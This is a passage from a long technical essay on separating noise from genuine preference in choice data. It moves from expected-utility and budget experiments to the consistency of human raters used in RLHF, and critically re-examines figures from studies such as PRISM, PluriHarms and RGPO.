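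The test is convincing for one person who answers many times, but these designs pool many people. Suppose that in the first pair, 65% of people prefer the safer option by 1.5 standard deviations of the noise, and the other 35% prefer the riskier one by 8. In the second pair, these differences are a quarter as large, so the majority makes many more errors while the minority remains almost unanimous. Overall, 61% choose the safer option in the first pair and 57% choose the riskier one in the second. The pooled choices pass the strict test for a common ratio effect even though everyone obeys expected utility. Such an extreme minority may be rare, but a majority reversal in pooled choices doesn't prove that individuals' preferences reverse.

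By the same test, the experiments of McGranaghan and colleagues showed the effect 10% of the time and its opposite 10% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low figure to the choice of gambles, since older studies concentrated on a narrow range of prizes and probabilities where the effect is strong. This explanation could reconcile much of the evidence. The results from the students in Zurich give good reason to believe that many people really violate expected utility with gambles of the classic kind, while the valuations suggest that the violation isn't a general feature of how people judge risk. A share of consistent respondents estimated from either source would then apply only to similar gambles.

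### Consistency in spending choices

Economists also test consistency by observing how people divide a budget. If someone buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more. Her choices are consistent with maximising a sensible utility function as long as these comparisons never contradict one another.

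Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears for $8. The next day the prices are reversed, and she spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. The first day's bundle would now have cost $8. Each choice implies that she prefers the bundle she bought that day to the other one.

Efficiency indices measure how serious such contradictions are. Afriat's index is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget and have no contradiction left. Here it is 0.8, since with only $8 a day, neither purchase would show a strict preference over the other bundle. Varian's index allows a different reduction for each budget, and the Houtman-Maks index is based on the fewest choices that must be dropped to remove the contradictions, which is one in this example.

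None of these is an error rate. In a preliminary draft, *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, Dembo (2019) argues that one outlier can distort Afriat's index, that Varian's index depends on the person's preferences, and that the Houtman-Maks index underestimates errors because many errors don't contradict any other choice. She assumes that people usually make their best choice but make a random error with some fixed probability. Her procedure repeatedly removes the choice involved in the most contradictions until no contradictions remain. In simulations with 100 choices, 30% of them errors, it found only about half of the errors, so a second step estimates how many it missed.

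Dembo applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 47 people each divided tokens between two risky assets 50 times. The median estimated error rate was 10%, and the middle half of participants had rates between 5% and 14.5%. We can't use these rates to work out how many of the 47 were consistent, because the method assumes that all of them were. Anyone whose preferences really were contradictory would receive a higher error rate. The highest estimate was 50%, the maximum the method allows, and a person with that rate may have had no consistent preference.

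Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof. Their null hypothesis is that a person chooses at random, and they accept that she approximately maximises utility only if the data provide enough evidence against it. They use a permutation method, which compares the actual data with reshuffled versions that show what random behaviour would look like. The difference from a traditional test matters most when budgets hardly overlap, because almost any choices are then free of contradictions. A traditional test would pass nearly everyone, while this one would be inconclusive for most of them.

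The test is almost certain to identify someone who approximately maximises utility if that person makes enough choices. With few choices it misses many such people, and at the 5% level it still accepts up to one in twenty of those who choose at random. The share who pass is therefore also an apparent share, and Cherchye and colleagues designed the test so that this share is more often too low than too high.

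## How consistent are the people who rate AI outputs?

Developers who train language models on people's preferences also have to separate noise from real disagreement. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare two responses to a prompt or score each response on a scale. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these judgments by giving each response a number. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher numbers.

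The usual reward model assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If output A's reward is 2 higher than output B's, raters should choose A 88% of the time. The reward model learns the same difference whether every rater prefers A but errs 12% of the time, or no rater errs and 12% prefer B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) that developers work hard on combining answers but seldom check whether the answers reflect preferences at all.

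### Agreement with others and with oneself

A researcher can check whether two raters give the same answer, whether one rater repeats her own earlier answer, and whether her answers are free of cycles. Agreement between raters is a poor guide to the other two properties.

Suppose two raters share every preference and each errs 16% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Two raters who never err, but have opposite preferences on 27% of the pairs, also agree 73% of the time.

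| Error rate | Pairs on which they share a preference | Agree with each other | Agree with their own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| 8% | 83% | 73% | 85% |
| 0% | 73% | 73% | 100% |

Agreement between raters sets a minimum for self-agreement, as long as their errors are independent. Suppose one rater chooses A with probability p and the other with probability q. The average probability that they repeat their own answers exceeds the probability that they match each other by (p − q)². Raters who nearly always agree must therefore be stable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated language models' responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so their own scores can hardly have been noisy.

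Low agreement between raters is hard to interpret because it can come from errors or from different preferences. When raters for *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) picked the better of two research proposals, their agreement was 0.238 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). If both options are equally popular, this means two raters agree 62% of the time. Raters with identical preferences and a 26% error rate would produce this figure, as would error-free raters who disagree about 38% of the pairs. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which tests a way of scoring several translations at once, avoids this ambiguity by comparing a rater's scores with her own earlier scores and, separately, with other people's.

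Self-agreement doesn't rule out cycles either, because someone can repeat the same cycle every time. A rater who always picks the longer response will agree with herself and never show a cycle, even if she would on reflection prefer some of the shorter ones.

### Large changes of score in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They represented each prompt as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs had to reach a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms. The researchers counted a pair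 as inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs, main text | 136 (19.9%) | 14 (100%) |
| Inconsistent pairs, appendix | 24,138 of 43,933 (54.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Raters with at least one, main text | 26.6% | 91% |
| Median rate per rater, appendix | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 100% for PluriHarms apparently means that for every pair of prompts, at least one rater scored the two prompts far apart, which is almost inevitable with around 95 raters per pair. The share of raters with at least one inconsistency also depends heavily on how many pairs each person rated. That share is 99.4% in the wider pool of PRISM pairs used for the appendix.

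The two PRISM rates are harder to reconcile because they use the same thresholds. If 136 pairs are 19.9% of the total, the total is about 683, but the appendix has 43,933, or 64 times as many. Of those, 26,582 have identical prompts, which is about 19 for each of the 1,396 raters. People rarely type the same prompt that often, so most of these pairs are probably different responses to a prompt that the rater entered once. A rater who scores a good response 80 and a bad response to the same prompt 40 has expressed a preference without contradicting herself. The 54.9% and the median of 56.4% are therefore weak evidence about self-agreement.

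The 19.9% figure has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to score one prompt as more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat.

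| | Observations | More than 15 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts | 281 | 82 |
| Different prompts | 392 | 106 in the expected direction, 31 in the opposite one |

These add up to 219, and the remaining 21 of the 240 presumably had scores exactly 15 points apart. So in 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%), the rater made the distinction the researchers thought she should make. The rate for equivalent prompts only is 29%.

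### What a 15-point threshold can detect

Ghafouri and colleagues treated changes of more than 15 points as substantial shifts rather than ordinary noise, because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. But if the changes were only noise, normally distributed around zero, 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation. That is more than the 19.9% for PRISM and not far below the 35.7% for PluriHarms, so neither rate is good evidence of anything beyond noise. If every rater's changes were half as large, the standard deviation would also halve, and 32% of changes would still exceed the new standard deviation.

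The size of the changes is more informative. If changes in PRISM scores were normally distributed and 19.9% of them reached 15 points, those larger changes would average about 21 points, but they average 34. Most scores must have been fairly stable while some moved a great deal, though mixing repeated responses with different ones would also produce this pattern.

In the appendix, the researchers replaced the 15-point threshold with multiples of each rater's own standard deviation and used a looser definition of similar prompts. They concluded that a stricter threshold reduces the inconsistencies but doesn't eliminate them. The last two columns below show what normally distributed noise would produce, one using the standard deviation of the signed changes and the other using that of their absolute sizes.

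| Threshold | PRISM | PluriHarms | Noise, signed | Noise, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 46.4% | 31.0% | 32% | 55% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 32.2% | 21.6% | 13% | 37% |
| 2 standard deviations | 21.2% | 14.7% | 5% | 23% |

The researchers probably used the absolute sizes of the changes, in which case every rate in the table is below what noise alone would produce. The rates at two standard deviations look much too high for noise when compared with the signed column, but the PRISM figures are impossible for signed changes that average zero. The variance of such changes is the average of their squares. The 21.2% of changes that reach two standard deviations would account for at least 85% of the variance (0.212 × 4), and the 11.0% between 1.5 and 2 would account for at least another 25% (0.110 × 2.25), which adds up to more than 100%.

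### When the wording changes but the request doesn't

The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms provide better evidence, because nobody expected the scores to differ.

| Subject of both prompts | Mean scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

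Raters were most consistent on the Goldman Sachs prompts, but nearly everyone considered those harmless, and scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to change. For the app, more than a third of raters changed their score by over 15 points, yet the mean barely moved because the increases and decreases cancelled out, as they would if they were noise. The same happened with the weights that rose with duration for some students and fell for others.

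Noise that averages zero doesn't lower the mean rating of 91 people by 15 points, so the wording of the reactor prompts must have had a systematic effect. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as raters reacting to surface features. But one prompt is about how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have thought the first was really more dangerous.

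The researchers also calculated an *inconsistency ratio*, which doesn't require matching prompts. They took the variance of a rater's scores for prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected if they had picked the same number of her scores at random. A ratio near 1 suggests that knowing the theme doesn't help predict her scores. Most raters averaged less than 1, and traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences between them. The ratio doesn't measure self-agreement, because a rater who scores the graphic prompt about the cat higher than the mild one does what the researchers expected but increases her variance within the theme.

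### The 44 identical repeats

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the same person had scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-attitude*: the rater has no real preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
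| *Constructed preference*: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| *Measurement artifact*: the rater misreads the response or the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of these 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores were far apart, so it doesn't mean that 57% of ratings or raters lack a real preference. To estimate how common non-attitudes are, we would also need the number of identical repeats with stable scores, which the article doesn't give. If all 44 cases came from the pool of about 683 pairs, the pool contained at most about 591 identical repeats, because the other 92 inconsistent pairs were not identical repeats. The 25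 non-attitudes could then be between 4% and 57% of identical repeats.

The categories also depend on the coder's judgment. The coder usually labeled a case a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine any preference that would explain the scores, so it is to be expected that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, got that label. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this link between content and category as evidence against inattention, but it follows largely from how they defined the categories. In four of the nine PRISM examples they describe, one of the scores is exactly 50, so some people may have chosen the midpoint just to get through the task.

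In a true-and-error model, a rater with no preference about a greeting will look like someone who has a preference and an error rate of 50%, even though her answers contradict no preference.

### Studies that planned their repeats

A few recent studies showed people the same items again and counted how many answers changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to a query on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

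If every change were an error in a choice between two options, the error rate would be 20%. The real rate could be lower, because the scale included "about the same", so moving from a slight preference to none also counted as a change. Some people may also have changed their minds in three days. With only 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unchanged answers is at least as wide as 57% to 79%, and wider if some of the ten people were much less stable than others. Answers of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one response much better. People err more when two responses are nearly equal, as they do with gambles.

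People seem steadier when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw some pairs again in reverse order, they gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average changes were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points, so every score that changed moved by one point. However, rating similarity is different from stating a preference, and 24 repeats are too few for a precise estimate.

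Most studies of this kind can measure how consistent a group is, but not how consistent each individual is. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which tests speech translation for Nigerian languages, placed five repeated items in each survey of 630. If a rater really repeats her answer 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from five repeats has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even with 20 the standard error is 9 points.

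### Cycles among raters

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot match every preference of a rater whose choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, however much data it has.

The older evidence on cycles is about search results. For *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) paid online workers to say which of two web pages was more relevant to a query. When workers had to pick one, 96% of triples were transitive. When they could also call the pages equivalent, only 75% were, compared with about 48% for random answers. Most of the intransitivity came from ties, since only 32% of triples with two or more ties were transitive. We would expect this if workers called pages equivalent whenever they couldn't tell them apart, because small differences can add up to a noticeable one,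 as they did with overlapping ranges of weights.

These results measure the consistency of combined answers, not of individual workers. At least three workers judged each pair, the researchers combined their answers by weighted majority, and hardly anyone judged all three pairs in a triple. Combining answers removes some errors, but it can also create cycles that aren't in any worker's own preferences. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier test in which six trained judges compared all the pairs themselves, and 99% of their triples were transitive.

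*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is the largest recent source for AI outputs, with 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. But the cycle rates it reports are for language models judging such answers, not for people.

| Judge | Triples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

Random choices on the three pairs in a triple form a cycle 25% of the time, so all three models did better than chance. How much better depends on which triples the researchers counted. They call a triple untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third then can't create a cycle. If they excluded those triples, random choices would form a cycle in 33% of the rest. If they also excluded triples where one answer loses both of the first two comparisons, the figure would be 50%.

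The human preferences in the collection could not provide a comparable rate. Many come from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The original compilers inferred that people preferred a later comment to an earlier one if the later one had a higher score. Since each comment has only one score, these preferences can't form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were. To measure cycles among human raters, a study would have to ask each person to compare three responses in all three pairs, more than once.

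## Should rater consistency be corrected for noise?

Whether to correct rater consistency for noise depends on the developer's purpose, because a correction that works for one purpose may fail for another. To estimate how many raters hold stable preferences, she needs a correct total but doesn't have to classify individual raters. To decide which raters to exclude, she has to judge each one. To train a reward model, she needs to know what raters prefer, and even a rater who often makes mistakes can help with that.

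### Screening out unreliable raters

Suppose the developer repeats ten comparisons for every rater and excludes anyone who changes five or more answers. A rater with stable preferences and an error rate of 20% changes 32% of her answers on average, but she is excluded 19% of the time. A rater who guesses changes half her answers on average, but she passes 38% of the time.

If 900 of 1,000 raters have stable preferences and the other 100 guess, we would expect the rule to exclude 168 stable raters and 62 guessers. Almost three-quarters of the excluded raters would be stable, and 38 guessers would remain.

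The share of stable raters is much easier to estimate. In this example, 77% of raters pass. Given pass rates of 81% for stable raters and 38% for guessers, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct share, 90%. So the developer can learn that one rater in ten is guessing, but can't identify which ones.

Allowing more changed answers would misclassify fewer stable raters as inconsistent but more guessers as consistent, just as wider intervals for time trade-off weights classify more inconsistent students as consistent. More repeats reduce both errors, but slowly.

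| Repeats per rater | Changed answers allowed | Stable raters excluded | Guessers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 19% | 38% |
| 20 | 8 | 16% | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 9% | 10% |

The rule also penalises people for the comparisons they happen to receive. If a rater errs 10% of the time on easy pairs and 30% on hard ones, she has a 2% chance of being excluded when her ten repeats are easy and 42% when they are hard. A fair rule would compare her with others who answered the same questions.

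### Removing noise before measuring disagreement

Noise within raters also makes them seem to disagree with each other more than they do. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed removing this noise first. They define a rater's *primary label* for an item as the one she would give most often if she labeled it repeatedly. They estimate the probability that a recorded label differs from the primary one, using questions that many datasets already repeat as attention checks. For datasets without repeats, they offer an approximation based on patterns in the table of raters and items.

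In the simplest case, every label has the same probability of flipping. Suppose that probability is 10% and 20% of raters call a comment toxic. The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. Two raters picked at random would give different labels 32% of the time, but their primary labels, before any flips, would differ only 22% of the time, so about a third of the apparent disagreement is noise.

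Gordon and colleagues wanted to know what proportion of people would agree with a classifier's decisions. The usual test compares each decision with a single label that combines everyone's answers, which hides minority answers. They compared each decision with each rater's primary label instead. In the usual test, classifiers that detect toxic comments had reached 0.95 on a scale where 1 means ranking every toxic comment above every harmless one and 0.5 means ranking them at random. When compared with primary labels, even a classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly would score only 0.73. For tasks such as recognising objects in photos, the change made little difference.

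This result is a good argument for correcting noise, because the correction makes the remaining disagreement more credible. Without it, a critic could attribute the low score to careless raters. But a rater's primary label may not reflect their preference. Someone who would call a comment toxic 51% of the time has the same primary label as someone who always would, and a rater who misreads a comment the same way every time has the wrong primary label.

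Researchers can now model disagreement in several ways instead of averaging it away. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists consistency within raters among the newer measures and warns that standard agreement statistics confuse ambiguous items with unreliable people. Some models predict each rater's answers separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models made larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others, and that having few answers from a rater mattered much less. The models may serve people with unusual views badly, or those raters may make more mistakes in their answers, which nobody can predict. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an estimate of each rater's noise.

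### Inconsistency that leans one way

The case for correction is weaker if inconsistency isn't random. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of the inconsistency ratio, which compares the variance of a rater's scores within a theme to the variance of all her scores. Raters below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her mean score was −0.65. The raters who seemed less consistent were more permissive, so a developer who excludes them will get stricter labels.

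To see how much the labels would change, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that excluding inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, 17 prompts flip when the five raters come from the more consistent half, and 11 flip when they come from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or all 28 of about 150. If it combines both halves, excluding the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the labels. Some labels would also flip if the raters were split at random, because a prompt with scores near 50 can get either label, but the researchers don't report how many.

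The 13-point gap is probably too large to come from guessing. A rater whose real scores average 70 would have to pick random numbers about two-thirds of the time to average 57. But the gap could arise even if every answer were stable. Suppose there are two raters who would never change a score, and ten prompts, five on a severe theme and five on a mild one.

| Rater | Severe prompts | Mild prompts | Mean score | Average inconsistency ratio |
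|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | all 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Permissive | 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | all 0 | 20 | about 0.8 |

The permissive rater considers only the two worst prompts harmful. Her scores vary within the severe theme, so her ratio is higher, although she is as consistent as the strict rater. With a different mixture of prompts, the strict rater could have the higher ratio. If something like this happened in PluriHarms, filtering by the ratio removed a point of view from the data. Repeating prompts would show whether this happened, because a permissive rater with stable views would give the same scores again.

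Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that the remedy should depend on the failure. If a rater has no preference about a greeting, they would discard her answer or give it less weight. If she forms a view on the spot, they would improve the question, for example by asking about accuracy and completeness separately instead of overall quality. If she misread the task, they would fix the instructions. They would keep real disagreement in the data.

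Repeating a question doesn't show whether raters understand it the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. If each applies her own meaning consistently, their disagreement looks like a difference in preferences when it is partly a difference in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some raters about how they understand the criteria.

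### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A statistician might reply that this calls for a better model of noise, with an error rate for each rater and a difficulty for each comparison. If a rater's error rate is e, her vote should count in proportion to ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.9 at an error rate of 5%, 1.4 at 20% and zero at 50%. Raters who guess would therefore have no influence, so nobody would have to decide whether they lack a real preference.

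Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these extensions exist and agree that a rater who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But they object that the same 75% could come from a rater who reacts to wording or position, and the reward model shouldn't learn those reactions.

Whether a model can separate these cases depends mostly on the data. A model can estimate how much a request's wording matters only if raters see more than one wording, and a fairly ordinary model is then enough. Such a model can also estimate the effect of position if the developer swaps the two responses for some raters. The classification into absent, constructed and misread preferences is therefore useful mainly for deciding what data to collect, after which a richer model could do much of the correcting.

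Correcting consistency for noise would still have to produce a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency does this. A reward model trained on many answers may already tolerate a lot of noise. If errors are symmetric, answer A still gets more than half the votes on average whenever most raters prefer it. Such errors therefore hardly ever reverse a vote among very many raters, but they can when there are only a few. When 60% of raters prefer A, a majority of five error-free raters will choose it 68% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, this falls to 61%.

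### Weighting raters by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method that gives some raters' votes more weight than others'. RGPO needs several votes on each comparison but no repeated questions.

Each vote is for response A, for response B or for a tie. The method assumes that every comparison also has one underlying label, which is A, B or tie. For each rater j, it estimates a table of probabilities, where C_j(t, k) is the probability that she votes k when the underlying label is t. If π(t) is the overall frequency of label t, then after seeing the votes k_j on a comparison,

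P(t | votes) ∝ π(t) × C_1(t, k_1) × C_2(t, k_2) × …

A program uses the current tables to find the probability of each label, then uses those probabilities to update the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene introduced the approach in 1979.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose A and B are equally common labels and ties never occur. Two raters who are right 60% of the time vote for A, and one who is right 90% of the time votes for B. The odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9), or 1 to 4, so the method chooses B.

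RGPO discards comparisons whose most probable label is a tie. It weights the others in training according to how much the raters agree, counting reliable raters' votes more heavily. The published formula gives these weights for four equally reliable raters.

| Votes | Training weight |
|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0.88 |
| 3–1 | 0.59 |
| 2–2 | 0.50 |

#### What the tests found

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two collections of human preferences. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824. They tried three existing training methods with and without RGPO, then measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two automatically judged benchmarks. One benchmark has two versions of the score, so there are 36 comparisons of training with and without RGPO.

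RGPO raised the win rate in 32 of the 36 and lowered it in four. The median change was a gain of 1.6 percentage points, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. All eight gains above five points came with the training method SimPO, and most of them came where SimPO alone had failed. For example, Llama's win rate on one benchmark was 36.9% before any of this training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 reduced it to 6.1%, and adding RGPO brought it back up to 26.1%, still below the original rate.

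It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from identifying unreliable people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of answers as one person. They found systematic differences between the positions, but a position may combine many people's answers. In MultiPref, RGPO also classified 29% of comparisons as ties instead of 12%, so it trained on 19% fewer pairs. Training time fell by 19% too, which the researchers credit to cleaner data, but having fewer pairs is enough to explain it. Dropping contested pairs might by itself produce some of the same gains.

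The researchers did test one simpler filter, which dropped the 4% of MultiPref answers that raters had marked as not confident or a random guess. With the most common training method, this raised the win rate on one benchmark from 43.7% to 45.2%, compared with 46.6% for RGPO. The filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on that benchmark, and less on the other, while removing far less data.

#### Unreliable, or in the minority?

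RGPO can't distinguish an unreliable rater from one who holds a minority view, because it measures reliability by agreement with a label inferred from everybody's votes. Huang and colleagues say they don't intend this label as the one objectively correct answer, but RGPO scores raters as if it were correct. The next table assumes that the inferred label always matches the majority's preference.

| Rater | Matches the inferred label | Repeats her own answer |
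|---|---|---|
| Shares the majority's preferences, errs 30% of the time | 70% | 58% |
| Disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs, never errs | 70% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer response, which the majority prefers on 70% of pairs | 70% | 100% |

RGPO treats all three raters as equally reliable. Repeating questions would distinguish the careless rater from the other two, but weighting raters by self-agreement would give full weight to the one who always picks the longer response.

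The reliability score averages a rater's accuracy over the three labels, so someone who never votes for a tie can't score above 0.67, even if she always picks the right response when there is one. The average score in MultiPref was 0.65. When raters split two against two, the method may call the comparison a tie and drop it, although all four may have strong preferences.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) offer a partial solution in *NUTMEG*. Their model gives each item a separate label for each group of raters, such as an age group, and treats an answer as noise only if it differs from the label for the rater's own group. They tested it on 150 simulated raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority, with five answers to each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, five older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, still found the majority's labels but increasingly missed the minority's.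 NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for the most similar older method.

The simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, so real data would be a harder test. Ivey and colleagues report that models trained on real labels processed by NUTMEG made better predictions. But NUTMEG requires the researcher to know which groups matter, and a rater whose views are unusual for her group will still look careless. Small groups also provide little data. With five raters drawn at random, about a third of the items would have no rater from a 20% minority.

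### Designing a study of raters

A study can measure a rater's consistency by asking her the same questions again, without relying on her agreement with others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that she is less likely to remember her answer. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 an item, for a budget of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and provides 100 repeats per rater, enough to estimate a self-agreement rate of 80% with a standard error of four percentage points.

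Some researchers prefer to repeat comparisons in different sessions, but the experiments with gambles suggest also repeating some within a session, so that changes of mind between sessions don't count as errors. The researcher should also swap the positions of the two responses when repeating a comparison, which would reveal a habit of picking the first.

Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option. This should be separate from a tie, since a rater may be sure that two responses are equally good. Raters who are unsure should probably still choose a response, because an error model needs a choice to compare with their answer when the question is repeated. The lottery experiments avoided this problem by asking people both where they were unsure and where they would switch. Raters could similarly choose a response and then mark the choice as hard.

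Estimating the error rate for a single comparison requires many raters. If 50 people answer a comparison twice and 32% change their answer, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 11% to 34%. With 200 people, it runs from about 15% to 26%. In smaller studies, the researcher will have to group comparisons of similar difficulty, perhaps by whether raters marked them as hard.

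Only some of this design rests on evidence from human feedback.

| Part of the design | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | Estimate error rates | Human feedback: raters often change answers to identical items, but the samples are small or selected |
| Two wordings of a request | Detect effects of wording | Human feedback: three equivalent pairs of prompts in PluriHarms |
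| Marking a choice as hard | Identify imprecise preferences | Mostly lotteries and health states, plus the confidence labels in MultiPref |
| A separate error rate for each comparison | Avoid mistaking hard questions for inconsistency | Choices between gambles |
| Three responses compared in all three pairs, twice | Estimate how many raters hold a cycle | Choices between gambles |
| Pairs with one plainly worse response | Expose rules of thumb | Choices between gambles and valuations of health states |

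The assumption that errors are independent also comes from experiments with gambles, where it sometimes fails. Raters work for longer and see more similar items, so fatigue and habit could make their errors more closely related.

Finally, the study should report the raw share, the corrected share and the range of shares consistent with the data. In the screening example, the raw share is 77%, and an error rate of 20% among stable raters gives a corrected share of 90%. If the repeats only narrow this error rate to between 15% and 22%, the share of stable raters could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, even before allowing for sampling error.
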